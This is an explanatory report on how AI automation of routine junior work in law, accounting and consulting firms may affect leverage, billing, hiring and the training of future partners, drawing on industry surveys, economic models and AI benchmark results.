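# How automating junior work affects career ladders in professional partnerships

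## What junior staff do in a professional partnership

A professional partnership is a firm owned by senior professionals who work in it and share its profits. Most large law firms, the big accounting firms and some consulting firms are partnerships. The partners oversee a larger number of junior staff, who research, draft, check and calculate, and whose time the firm sells to clients. A few juniors become partners after about a decade, but most leave before then. AI systems now do a growing share of the routine work that used to fill juniors' first years. Lawyers, consultants and economists have begun to argue about whether a firm that needs fewer juniors today will still be able to find partners later.

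### How a large law firm is built

Equity partners are at the top of a large law firm and own shares of its profits. Non-equity partners have the title but earn mostly a salary. Associates are qualified lawyers below partner rank, and many come straight from law school. In the trade, "leverage" means the number of non-partner professionals per equity partner.

Strom (2026) reports in *Simpson Thacher Bucks Industry as Equity Partner Ranks Swell* that Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, a New York law firm, had 229 equity partners and 149 non-equity partners in 2025, with nearly seven lawyers under each equity partner. That ratio counts non-equity partners among the lawyers underneath, and subtracting them leaves roughly 1,400 associates and other salaried lawyers. Profits per equity partner were nearly $8.6 million.

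The non-equity tier is fairly new. In the early 1990s fewer than 5% of lawyers at the top-ranked American firms belonged to it, and by 2022 the share was 16%, according to Adam Smith, Esq.'s *Non Equities Your Problem Tier* (2023). Non-equity partners now make up 52.1% of all partners in the Am Law 100, *The American Lawyer* magazine's list of the hundred US firms with the highest revenue, and 92.4% at one firm, according to Above the Law's *What Even Is A Biglaw Partner These Days?* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Will Big Law Firms Actually Grow Their Equity Ranks in 2026?* (2025) reports that the number of equity partners fell by 0.5% in the first nine months of 2025, while the number of non-equity partners grew by 6%. The number of new partners a firm announces may therefore be a poor guide to how many people now share its profits.

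Law firms charge for most work by the hour, multiplying each lawyer's hourly rate by the time they record. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) found that 90% of spending on legal services still goes through standard hourly arrangements, which have dominated since the 1950s. The average standard rate at Am Law 100 firms passed $1,000 in 2025, while at other firms it was around $600.

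Lawyers usually take years to make partner, and many then wait longer for a share of the profits. *The American Lawyer* polled about 350 recently promoted partners in 2021. Nearly 60% had taken five to ten years and another 31% had taken 11 to 15, according to ABA Journal's *Path to BigLaw partnership gets longer for some, new survey finds*. About 64% were non-equity partners, who do not share in the profits. PwC's *2025 Partner Management Report*, a survey of Am Law 100 firms, found that ten of the 21 firms that answered required lawyers to spend time as non-equity partners before gaining equity, and nine more usually did. The median time was five years. A lawyer who made non-equity partner after eight years and waited the median time would start sharing in the profits after thirteen.

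### The Cravath system

Much of this structure goes back to Paul Cravath, who in 1899 joined the New York firm that now bears his name. According to Cravath, Swaine & Moore's own history, most lawyers then worked in one- and two-lawyer offices, and trainees made a living from whatever clients they could bring in. Swaine (1946), a partner at the firm, adds in *The Cravath Firm and Its Predecessors* that several associates were unpaid and earned their desk room by helping with office business. Cravath put every associate on a salary and required that all business belong to the firm.

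Paul Cravath gave most weight to grades and recruited from the law schools, only rarely from other firms, because he thought older men would bring habits he did not want. A new associate watched a senior lawyer break a large problem into parts, then took one small part and worked through it exhaustively. At other firms, new associates commonly learned on small cases of their own. Cravath's associates also moved between partners and clients for several years before they could specialise. Those who proved able to delegate got younger assistants, whom they trained in the same way.

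Cravath held that nobody except a few scholars and specialists should stay more than six years unless the partners had decided to admit him. This is an up-or-out rule, under which a junior who is not promoted by a set time must leave. By 1940 the wait for partnership had lengthened to about eight years. Swaine defended the rule by arguing that a man passed over would lose ambition, grow careless and block the juniors behind him. In return, the firm promised juniors that it would not bring anyone in above them, and it made three exceptions in four decades. In 1948 it had 23 partners and a legal staff of more than a hundred, which implies a leverage, or ratio of juniors to partners, of more than three.

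*How Green Was My Valley?* (2003), a study of law firms in Silicon Valley, recounts how other firms copied the system until it became the main structural model for prestigious American practices. Few firms now run it as Cravath designed it, and only one of the 22 that answered PwC's question about it was strictly up-or-out. Cravath created a tier of salaried partners in November 2023, and Above the Law's *Top Biglaw Firm Debuts Nonequity Partnership Tier* (2026) lists the firms that later did the same, including Paul Weiss, Cleary, Debevoise, Sullivan & Cromwell and, in March 2026, Sidley. The ladder was changing for reasons that had little to do with AI, which makes it harder to say how AI has affected it.

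### Accounting and consulting

Accounting and consulting firms have the same broad shape as law firms. PwC's *Our focus on audit quality* reports 13.9 other team members for each engagement leader in its US audit practice. EY (2025) counted 13,804 audit and IT professionals in the United States, about two-thirds of them in the lowest ranks. Of the 657 promotions KPMG made in its UK audit practice in a year, 12 were to partner. Consultants call the people who bring in business finders, those who manage projects minders, and those who do the analysis grinders. Accounting and consulting firms differ from law firms mostly in pricing and ownership. An audit client usually agrees a fee for the whole audit, and many consulting clients pay by the project, so the fee has to cover the cost of junior hours, whereas law clients buy the hours themselves. Maister's *The Anatomy of a Consulting Firm* (2004)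 points out that cheap junior time lowers the cost of delivering the work under either kind of fee. Some consulting firms have also sold shares to the public, which law firms in most of the United States may not do.

### Five functions of the junior layer

Profit is the most visible thing a firm gets from its juniors. It bills clients a multiple of the juniors' salaries for their work, and Maister attributed a significant portion of partners' earnings to the difference. In *The AI Becker problem*, a Silicon Continent essay, the economist Luis Garicano puts the price of a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

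The chance of promotion also gives junior staff a reason to work hard, since they know that only a minority will make partner. A partner cannot easily tell whether an associate made good use of nine hours on a memo, and the hope of promotion keeps associates working when nobody is checking. Marc Galanter and Thomas Palay based their theory of the law firm as a promotion tournament on this point, though critics answer that partners do check the work, because they read and revise the drafts.

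Working with junior staff also shows a firm who is able. Cravath hired on the best academic records in the country and still could not predict who would succeed. Swaine recalled men with the finest academic records who never became capable of independent responsibility, and others with excellent judgement who could not learn to delegate. The firm discovered this only through years of working with them. A large intake lets a firm judge recruits over time instead of relying on an accurate interview. Consulting firms have used this method too, according to *AI Is Upending How Consulting Firms Hire Talent* (Tarki and Raczynski, 2026), hiring large cohorts, doing little early screening for leadership and expecting most recruits to leave.

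People worry most about the training function. Maister compared the consulting firm to a medieval craftsman's shop, where the master teaches apprentices the craft in return for their labour. Most firms start newcomers on their most standardised work so that they can learn the basic techniques. Some of what juniors learn there is tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody can fully write down and that people acquire by working beside someone who has it. Juniors seldom have the money to buy such an education, so they do cheap or profitable routine work for the firm in exchange. In this report, "apprenticeship exchange" refers to this bargain.

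Finally, some junior staff rise to senior posts and take over the clients of retiring partners. Others fill posts outside the firm. Cravath's departing associates went to clients, rival firms and law faculties, and Cravath often referred new business to them.

A single piece of work can serve several purposes at once. Suppose an associate reviews two hundred contracts for an acquisition. The client pays for her hours, and she stays late because she wants to become a partner. She learns to recognize dangerous clauses while the partner sees how careful she is. The firm also gains a possible successor in ten years' time. Garicano calls training a joint product of billable work, and selection is arguably one too.

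### The argument that automation breaks the ladder

An AI system that reviews the two hundred contracts gets the client an answer, but it leaves nobody better trained and tells the partner nothing about the associate. From this observation comes an argument that has spread quickly through the professions. Garicano gave it an economist's form. James O'Dowd, who heads the firm Patrick Morgan, gave it a practitioner's in Bloomberg Government's *AI Quietly Rewrites Professional Services Firms' Talent Model* (2026), and it now turns up regularly in the press, for instance in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* and, for accountants as well as lawyers, in Hartford Business Journal's *AI threatens the training ground for young lawyers, accountants*. Its steps are these, with the later sections that test each one in brackets:

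1. Partners profit from junior hours. (*Leverage: how partners earn from junior hours*)
2. AI can do that work more cheaply. (*Which junior tasks AI can take over*)
3. Firms therefore hire fewer juniors. (*Entry-level hiring since 2022 and AI's part in it*; for the longer run, *The ratio of juniors to seniors after automation*)
4. With fewer juniors, incentives, selection and training weaken. (*The promotion tournament with fewer contestants* on incentives; *Up-or-out rules and the selection of partners* on selection; *Paying for training with routine work* on training)
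5. Firms cannot get able seniors any other way. (*Whether judgement can be learned without routine work*; *Where human expertise ends up*)

The conclusion is that firms no longer produce enough new partners and expertise becomes concentrated in an ageing senior group. *Where human expertise ends up* examines this conclusion, *Whether firms stay partnerships* covers what would happen to ownership, and *What the models and the evidence support* gives the overall assessment.

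The argument needs every one of these steps, and several could be wrong. Cheaper routine work, the second step, leads to less hiring, the third, only if firms have nothing else worth giving juniors to do. Harvard Business Review's *AI Is Changing the Structure of Consulting Firms* (2025) predicts that the consulting pyramid will collapse into a narrow "obelisk" of small teams once AI takes over the work that justified thousands of junior hours. Luis Rayo, an economist who has modelled the problem with Garicano, describes two opposing effects in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). AI makes the beginner's simple tasks worthless to the firm, but it also makes the advanced trainee more productive. Whether taking on an apprentice is still profitable depends on which effect grows faster.

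Premise 4 makes three claims, and some could be true while others are false. Maister's analysis even suggests the opposite of the claim about incentives. At a given rate of growth, a firm with fewer juniors per senior has to promote a larger share of them, so each has a better chance of promotion and more reason to try. This argument doesn't apply to selection, because a smaller intake gives the partners fewer people to choose from, however hard those people work.

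Lateral hiring, the recruitment of experienced people from elsewhere, weakens premise 5 less than it first appears to. Of 407 partners in Leopard Solutions' *SurePoint Technologies Inaugural Partner Satisfaction Survey*, 84% had joined their firm after working elsewhere, but that figure covers moves at any career stage, including moves by associates. In PwC's figures on entry to the equity tier, the median firm's direct lateral hires in 2024 equalled 2.7% of its existing equity partners, while promotions of non-equity partners who had spent their whole careers at the firm equalled 6.0%. Hiring from a rival also doesn't increase the total number of experienced people. One firm can stop training and hire from its rivals, but if every firm does this, there will be nobody to hire unless other employers, such as companies' own legal and finance departments, do the training.

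*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) similarly concludes that, in the economy as a whole, a technology that replaces entry-level work and makes expert judgement more valuable can erode the future supply of that judgement, to the extent that it cuts juniors off from the most productive mentors and firms. A shortage of partners would appear long after the hiring decisions that caused it, since a lawyer who joins a firm in 2026 and takes thirteen years to reach equity gets there in 2039. For now, nearly all the available evidence concerns the argument's premises rather than its conclusion.

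## Leverage: how partners earn from junior hours

An equity partner earns money by selling her own hours and by keeping part of what clients pay for other people's hours. This second source of income is a firm's most direct reason to hire juniors, and it shrinks if AI does their work and clients stop paying for the time.

### Maister's identity

The consultant David Maister (1994), in *Results and Rewards in the Multi-Group Firm*, broke a partner's profit into four factors that multiply together:

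profit per partner = margin × rate × utilisation × leverage

Margin is the share of fees left after expenses, rate is the average fee for an hour of work, utilisation is the number of hours each professional bills in a year, and leverage is the number of professionals per partner. As fractions, these are profits over fees, fees over hours, hours over professionals and professionals over partners. Multiplied together, they cancel to profits over partners, so the equation is true of any firm by definition. The terms cancel only if leverage counts partners as professionals too, which makes it one higher than the number of non-partners per partner.

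KM/JD Consulting's *Law Firm Profitability Cases* (2011) works through an invented firm with 100 partners and 250 associates. The firm charges an average of $369 an hour, each lawyer bills 1,857 hours, there are 3.5 lawyers per partner, and 40% of fees are profit. Multiplying these figures gives a profit of $960,000 per partner. Associates bring in $150 million of the firm's $240 million in fees.

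Law firms can earn high profits per equity partner with few or many lawyers per partner. Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz made about $12.2 million per equity partner in 2025, the most of any large US firm, according to LawFuel's *$12 Million Paydays, a $10 Billion Firm, and Biglaw's Best Run* (2026). Its revenue was $5.1 million per lawyer and its margin about 78%, which implies only about three lawyers per equity partner, counting the partner. Simpson Thacher made $8.6 million per equity partner, with nearly eight lawyers per equity partner and revenue of roughly $2 million per lawyer. A firm staffed like Simpson Thacher has more to lose if clients stop paying for junior hours.

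Maister valued some of the four factors more than others. Raising utilisation means working longer, which he called the donkey strategy, and raising margin is mostly a matter of controlling overheads. He valued a higher rate more because it means the market values the work more. He also valued higher leverage because, to shift work to cheaper people, a group has to find new ways of delivering it and train people to do what they could not do before. Giving the same work to an AI system also cuts the cost of delivery, but in the identity the saving appears as a higher margin and lower leverage. Maister measured a group's underlying health by multiplying rate by leverage, so a firm that automated well could look less healthy by his measure.

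How much leverage a firm can use depends on its work. In a later essay on consulting, from 2004, Maister compares standardised work to a pharmacy, where clients want a familiar remedy at the lowest price. Such work brings low fees and uses many juniors per senior. Novel, high-stakes work, which he compares to brain surgery, brings high fees and uses few. He writes that a pharmacy practice can hold down its costs with either junior time or time-saving tools such as templates and systems. So he already saw software as a substitute for juniors in the practices that employ the most of them.

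### How leverage has moved

Published leverage figures are hard to compare because sources treat non-equity partners differently. Citi, a bank that surveys law firms, divides the number of lawyers who are not equity partners by the number who are. Henderson, in *From Big Law to Lean Law*, divides all lawyers, including equity partners, by equity partners, which adds one to the result. PwC's *2024 Law Firm Statistical Survey* also gives a ratio of non-partner lawyers to partners of both kinds, which moves non-equity partners from the top of the fraction to the bottom. Simpson Thacher's leverage in 2025 is nearly seven by Citi's method, nearly eight by Henderson's and a little under four by PwC's.

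Leverage has risen over the long run. Henderson found that the number of lawyers per equity partner in the Am Law 100 rose from 2.87 in 1994 to 4.49 in 2011, or from 1.87 to 3.49 excluding the partners themselves. Associates accounted for only part of the growth. Between 2010 and 2011, the number of associates at the 250 largest US firms fell by 1.3%, while the number of lawyers who were neither partners nor associates grew by 17.2%. At Simpson Thacher, according to Strom, leverage was only four in 2018, and profits per equity partner have more than doubled since. The firm created its non-equity tier that year, but the lawyers in it explain only about 0.65 of the increase in leverage. Most of the rest came from adding other salaried lawyers faster than equity partners.

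Leverage kept rising in 2025. LawFuel reports that Am Law 100 firms ended the year with 4% more lawyers, with nearly 7% more non-equity partners and 2% more equity partners. Mayer Brown's figure of a 0.5% fall in equity partners covers a wider group of firms and only the first nine months. LawFuel also cites Citi's estimates that leverage rose by 4.4% at firms ranked 51 to 100 and by 5.1% at those ranked 101 to 200. These smaller firms hired salaried lawyers but ended up with fewer equity partners.

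*Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* (Miranda, 2026) compares hours worked at the average firm in Thomson Reuters' data, because headcounts do not show who does the work. In the decade before the pandemic, associates worked an average of 1.26 hours for every hour an equity partner worked. The ratio reached 1.55 in the last quarter of 2025, above the previous record of 1.44 in 2008, and was 1.47 in both of the first two quarters of 2026. The drop may be seasonal, since the ratio is usually higher in the second half of the year. Non-equity partners worked about 0.50 hours per equity-partner hour during the financial crisis and 0.91 in the second quarter of 2026.

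The first of these ratios has risen, when it should be falling if AI were already removing associates' hours faster than equity partners'. Firms were also hiring at the time, whereas in 2008 they were laying people off. But "associate" covers everyone from a new graduate to a lawyer about to make partner, so first-years could have lost hours without the average showing it. The ratio also rises when a firm limits its number of equity partners.

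Citi found that 63% of large firms expected generative AI to affect their leverage, up from 43% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds*. Gretta Rusanow of Citi said that a more senior workforce costs more and that firms will want that cost justified.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a partner has three associates who each bill 1,800 hours a year at $600 an hour. The firm collects 90% of what they bill, or about $2.92 million. Each associate costs $450,000, so the partner earns about $1.57 million from the three. Suppose AI then takes over 40% of their hours.

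| | Clients pay | Associates cost | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $2.92m | $1.35m | $1.57m |
| Hours fall 40%, all three associates stay | $1.75m | $1.35m | $0.40m |
| Hours and headcount both fall 40% | $1.75m | $0.81m | $0.94m |
| Headcount falls 40%, clients pay the old total | $2.92m | $0.81m | $2.11m |

None of these figures includes the cost of the AI. If the partner keeps all three associates and has no other work for them, revenue falls by 40% but her profit falls by about three-quarters, because their cost stays the same. Cutting headcount proportionally recovers some of the loss. Her profit rises only if clients keep paying close to the old price.

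The real saving is the $540,000 that the firm no longer spends on associates, and the price determines how the partner and her clients divide it. If clients pay 40% less, they get all of it plus about $630,000 of her former profit. If they pay about 19% less, she earns what she did before, and with any smaller discount she earns more.

When a firm automates junior work, clients on a fixed fee keep paying the same amount until they renegotiate. Audit firms and many consulting firms already charge fixed fees, so they can keep the savings at first. They probably lose some of the savings when a rival offers to do the next job for less.

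### What clients pay in 2025 and 2026

Law firms still sell most of their work by the hour, so they normally cannot bill for the hours they save. To charge the same for a job that takes 40% fewer hours, the firm in the example would have to raise its rate from $600 to $1,000.

Rates are rising quickly, but at 7% a year a firm would still need about seven and a half years to get from $600 to $1,000, and its associates' pay would be rising too. Thomson Reuters found that the rates firms agreed with clients rose by an average of 7.3% in 2025. *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) shows a 7.0% rise in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and the Thomson Reuters Institute (2026) puts the increase at Am Law 100 firms at almost 10%. The Texas Lawbook, using Citi's data, gives a national figure of 9.7% for 2025.

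AI is probably not the main reason for these rate increases. Thomson Reuters found that law firm leaders were worried about justifying their current rates, and were not using AI to argue for higher ones. It attributes part of the rise to the largest firms' focus on private-equity deals, which bring in very high fees.

A fixed fee would let a firm keep some of what AI saves, but neither firms nor clients have moved far toward fixed fees. Corporate legal departments told Thomson Reuters that they want firms to propose new kinds of pricing. Firms complain that clients convert any proposal back into an hourly rate. More than 80% of senior in-house lawyers do not require their outside firms to use AI, and most clients do not know whether those firms use it.

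Clients already get informal discounts when firms write off some of the time that associates record. On average, firms collect 85.6% of the value of that time, the lowest share for any group of lawyers. If AI removed exactly the hours that clients don't pay for, a firm could lose about a seventh of its associates' hours without losing revenue. Thomson Reuters gives this as one reason firms have kept hiring while buying AI.

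Clients can also take their work elsewhere. In 2025 they moved routine matters, and some moderately complex ones, to firms that in many cases charged 40% less. As a result, they paid less per hour on average than in 2024, even though the average firm had raised its rates. The Thomson Reuters Institute found that demand at midsize firms was lagging by early 2026, so this shift may have slowed. Clients also held back rate increases after the 2008 financial crisis, when firms used to raising their rates by 5% or 6% a year had to settle for about 2%. Rate growth stayed slow for nearly a decade.

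Average profits per equity partner in the Am Law 100 rose by 14% in 2025, to $3.59 million. Firms charged more per hour and sold more hours, so they have not yet faced the large fall in hours that would test their pricing.

### Leverage as a way to save experts' time

Maister's identity describes a firm that buys associates' hours at one price and sells them at another, but it does not explain why the associates don't leave and sell those hours themselves. Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, answer that the hours are worth more when a partner is available to help. An expert can solve far more problems than she has time to handle. If juniors handle the easy ones and bring her only the hard ones, clients benefit from her knowledge on all of them.

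In the model, a lawyer's skill is the share of client problems she can solve, and clients pay more for greater skill. A partner with *n* associates produces work worth

*v* × (*n* + 1)^θ

where *v* is what the partner would produce alone, and θ is a number between zero and one. The whole team's time sells at a price that reflects the partner's skill, but the team spends some of that time explaining and coordinating. The lower θ is, the more time it loses. A partner who wants more associates also needs better ones, because each of them will get less of her help.

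Garicano and Hubbard estimated θ, which measures how fast the benefit of adding people declines, using data on 9,283 law offices from the 1992 US Census of Services. They assumed that partners keep hiring until one more associate brings in only as much as he costs, then compared that cost with the average revenue per lawyer. For general practice they put θ at 0.71, which means that a partner's first associate adds 64% of a full person's time. For corporate law θ was about 0.87, so a first associate adds 83%. For lawyers who bring negligence claims it was about 0.50, so a first associate adds 41%.

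In an earlier version of *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard concluded that dividing work between partners and associates raises output by at least 30%. Without it, average revenue per lawyer would have been at most $175,000 instead of $227,000. The highest earners gain most. Among partners with associates, the division of work raised median pay from at most $148,000 to $167,000, and pay at the 95th percentile by at least 50%. In the published version (2016), they call the overall effect "substantial but not dramatic", because lawyers' problems are diverse and their solutions tend to be customised.

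In *Managerial Leverage Is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Garicano and Hubbard (2007) found that law firms have more associates per partner in larger markets, where lawyers specialise more. This supports the idea that deeper expertise is worth spreading over more people's time. However, the data are from 1992, and the average partner in them had only 0.6 associates. Garicano and Hubbard also assume that associates will not accept lower pay to work under a more skilled partner, even if they would learn more. Their model therefore leaves out the apprenticeship exchange, which may be one reason juniors are profitable.

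The theory's prediction about AI depends on whether AI replaces associates or helps them. Suppose an associate can work through 100 questions a month and has to pass 20 of them to a partner, who has time for 60. The partner can support three associates, who together handle 300 questions. If AI answers the easiest 60 of every 100, only 120 questions still reach the associates, and they pass half of those to the partner. The partner is as busy as before but needs only 1.2 associates. If AI instead helps each associate answer more questions, so that he passes on 10 instead of 20, the same partner can support six. *The ratio of juniors to seniors after automation* discusses which is more likely.

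In both cases the partner still spends all her time on hard questions. Selling fewer junior hours need not reduce her income, which depends on what clients will pay for her knowledge. This is a better prospect for partners than losing a mark-up on junior time, but it lasts only as long as AI cannot answer the hard questions too. The fast-rising rates at the most expensive firms fit the theory, though the boom in private-equity work would explain them equally well.

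### Whether cheaper legal work brings more of it

The worked example assumes that clients bring the firm no extra work when the price falls. Gary Wingens, who chairs the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, disputes this in Bloomberg Law's *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026). He cites the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Wingens likewise expects clients to go ahead with matters they once postponed or abandoned because of cost. One client of his firm had turned down a large project after seeing the price. Using AI, the firm cut the expected cost by roughly 70% despite higher hourly rates, and the project brought in revenue the firm would not otherwise have had. He also expects clients who use AI themselves to do more deals and need more lawyers for them.

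The project is a clear gain for the firm because the client would not have bought it at the old price. Other clients would have paid the full price, and they will want the lower one too. At 30% of the old price, a firm needs more than three projects to bring in the revenue that one used to.

Whether demand grows enough to replace the lost hours depends on how strongly clients respond to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If AI removes 40% of the hours from every matter and the hourly rate stays the same, each matter costs 40% less, and clients have to buy 67% more matters to keep total hours unchanged. They will do so if they keep their total spending the same, which corresponds to an elasticity of one. Total hours grow only if the elasticity is above one.

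Demand must respond more strongly to price to keep junior hours from falling. If juniors account for half of the bill, removing 40% of their hours lowers the price by only 20%. Clients must then buy 67% more matters to keep juniors as busy as before, which requires a price elasticity of about 2.3. Higher hourly rates make this harder because they cancel part of the price cut. Thomson Reuters describes many legal departments' budgets as stagnant, and a department with a fixed budget has an elasticity of exactly one. It can buy more matters as they become cheaper, but if hourly rates rise by 7%, it buys about 7% fewer hours.

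Demand for legal work has been strong. Thomson Reuters measures it in billable hours, which grew by 1.9% at the average firm in 2025 and by 2.7% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 0.6% a year since 2010. In January 2026 the company forecast that demand would be shrinking by mid-year, but in the second quarter demand was on course for its strongest year since 2021 (Thomson Reuters Institute, 2026).

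This growth does not show that clients are responding to lower prices. Hourly rates were rising, and Thomson Reuters attributes the 2025 surge to tariffs, trade wars and regulatory changes. The price of a whole matter may still have fallen, as it did for Wingens's client, but figures on hours do not measure this. They do show that AI has not yet reduced the total amount of work law firms do. Either AI has saved little time so far, or new work has filled the time it saved.

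Clients can also buy cheaper legal work without creating jobs for law firms' juniors. Henderson describes the growth of legal outsourcing companies, which do tasks such as document review at lower cost. One of them, Pangea3, reported growing by 40% to 60% a year while demand at large law firms was flat. Employment at US law offices fell by more than 47,000 between 2004 and 2010, a period that includes the financial crisis. Over the longer period from 1998 to 2010, employment in the census category that covers other legal services rose from 9,800 to 23,504. Wingens accepts that clients' legal departments will also use AI to take back more routine work, but he expects growth in their business to produce more of the difficult matters that they send out.

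His argument also depends on demand growing quickly. If AI removed 40% of the hours from each matter over five years, clients would have to buy nearly 11% more matters every year to keep total hours level. That is about four times as fast as hours grew in early 2026, and law firms would have to compete with outsourcing companies and their own clients for the extra work.

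## Which junior tasks AI can take over

The worked example of a partner with three associates assumed that AI would take over 40% of the associates' hours. The real share depends on how juniors spend their time and how well AI does each task. Junior lawyers mostly review documents, check contracts before a deal, research points of law and write first drafts. Junior bankers and consultants build spreadsheets and slides, and junior auditors test samples of transactions. All of them spend some time with clients.

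### Three ways to need fewer juniors

Suppose an associate takes ten hours to report on the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. AI replaces him if it can write an equally good report that the partner treats as she would have treated his. If he instead uses AI to finish in six hours, three associates can do the work of five. The partner can also do without an associate when the AI's report is worse than his, if correcting it takes her less time than briefing him and correcting his.

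*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) draws similar distinctions and adds that firms might keep their juniors but give them harder work. Tests of AI working alone show how close it is to replacing a junior, while experiments in which juniors use AI show how much faster it makes them. Whether partners can do without juniors depends on how long partners take to check an AI's work. We have less evidence on this because the main experiments on legal work recruited students.

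### Document review and due diligence

In document review, AI mostly makes people faster. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave law students legal complaints to work through with AI highlighting, AI summaries, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries made no difference, and the two together helped less than highlighting alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a tool built solely for court files in which a creditor asks to win because the debtor never responded. Reviewers who used it were faster and more accurate.

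Due diligence is harder to automate because the product is a finished report. In one task from a benchmark built by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, the AI must read the contracts of a company that is up for sale, find the clauses that apply when its ownership changes, and write a report for the deal team. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that the best model met 93.6% of the grading criteria on Harvey's tasks but fully completed only 14.2% of the tasks. By November, Artificial Analysis had a new leader on a revised version of the test, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, which met 94.4% of the criteria and fully completed 20.8% of the tasks.

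Much of this gap arises because tasks with more criteria give AI more chances to miss one. If an AI had a 94.4% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would complete 84% of tasks with three criteria but only 21% of tasks with 27. An associate's report would probably miss some criteria too, so a 21% pass rate doesn't mean that AI is only a fifth of the way to replacing an associate.

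Other legal tests give very different results, partly for the same reason. Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranks models on short legal reasoning questions. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* covers 160 tasks with exact answers. One task, on two companies' liability under the Oil Pollution Act, has only three criteria. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports scores on Legal Research Bench. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* is a separate run of Harvey's benchmark.

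| Test | What counts as success | Best score, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (Vals AI) | The right answer to a short question | 88.6% |
| Corporate-law tasks (Mercor) | Every criterion met at the first attempt | 73.4% |
| Legal Research Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | Every criterion met | 55% |
| Harvey's benchmark (Vals AI) | Every criterion met | 27.1% |
| Harvey's benchmark (Artificial Analysis) | Every criterion met and nothing important made up | 20.8% |

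Scores on whole tasks are rising fast. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best result on Harvey's benchmark rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. In Vals AI's run, the leading model takes 29 minutes and costs $10.55 per task. An associate at $600 an hour costs that much for about one minute of work, so almost all the cost of using AI for these tasks is the cost of checking its output.

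### Research memos and first drafts

The best experiments on lawyers' work concern research and writing. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students using GPT-4 worked 12% to 32% faster, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, but the quality of their work barely changed.

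Quality did improve with the next generation of tools. For *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete six tasks typical of a junior associate's work. For each task, they randomly assigned each student to use OpenAI's o1-preview, Vincent AI (which looks up legal sources before it answers), or no AI. The tools saved 12% to 37% of the time, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), and o1-preview raised quality by 10% to 28%. Michigan Law (2025) reports that work done with AI was considerably better on four of the six tasks.

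In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 second- and third-year students played associates. They had up to 75 minutes to write a partner a memo on an unfamiliar legal rule, using five sources, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that the AI group's memos were 50% to 70% better and took less time. At the end of the trial, all the students had 20 minutes to revise a different memo with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. *Whether judgement can be learned without routine work* covers what the students learned.

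Gemini 2.5 Pro also does well without a student. In a blind comparison, law professors preferred its answers to their colleagues' about 76% of the time (Salinas et al., 2026). Models have improved a good deal since, so these trials may understate what AI can do with a clearly defined research question and overstate how much a student adds.

AI tools matched or beat a group of in-house commercial lawyers at writing first drafts of contracts in a 2025 comparison, according to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). The tasks ranged from single clauses to complex commercial agreements. AI seems weaker at the negotiation that follows a first draft. The best model scored 50% on RedlineBench, a test of marking up contracts, according to Zhang and colleagues, whose employer helped create the test.

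### Financial models, consulting projects and audit tests

*BankerToolBench* (2026) sets AI 100 tasks of the kind that fill junior bankers' long hours. Some require a spreadsheet that values a company by its expected cash flows, and others a slide deck for a client. Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark covers similar work in banking, consulting and corporate law, with tasks written by people from those professions. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports that at the benchmark's launch in January 2026, the best models completed 27.3% of the banking tasks, 22.7% of the consulting tasks and 25.9% of the legal tasks. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 was completing 68.6% across the three fields (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, 2026), though part of the rise came from Mercor rewriting the tasks to make them clearer. Banking still looks harder for AI than law. The best model met 77.1%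 of the criteria on average in Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*, compared with 88.9% on the corporate-law tasks.

In an early experiment, GPT-4 helped consultants work faster and better on a task within its abilities. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19% less likely to get the right answer, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Current models can do far more than GPT-4, but they still have limits that a junior may not notice.

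Real jobs also involve finding out what is wanted, and benchmarks often leave this out. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models the regular work of their research organisation, Epoch, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

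There is much less evidence on audit testing, in which a junior compares a sample of a client's transactions with invoices, contracts and bank records. The work should suit AI because each comparison has a definite answer, but the test is meant to find rare errors, and an AI that gets 95% of the comparisons right could still miss them.

### Client contact

AI has made the least progress in dealing with clients in person. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports the views of public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. Most saw only a limited role for AI in court, and one said that getting information out of a client takes a personal relationship. They did see uses for it in other communication, such as rewriting a letter in simpler language. Junior staff at large firms probably have more routine contact with clients, such as chasing documents and answering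 simple questions by email, and AI can take over more of that.

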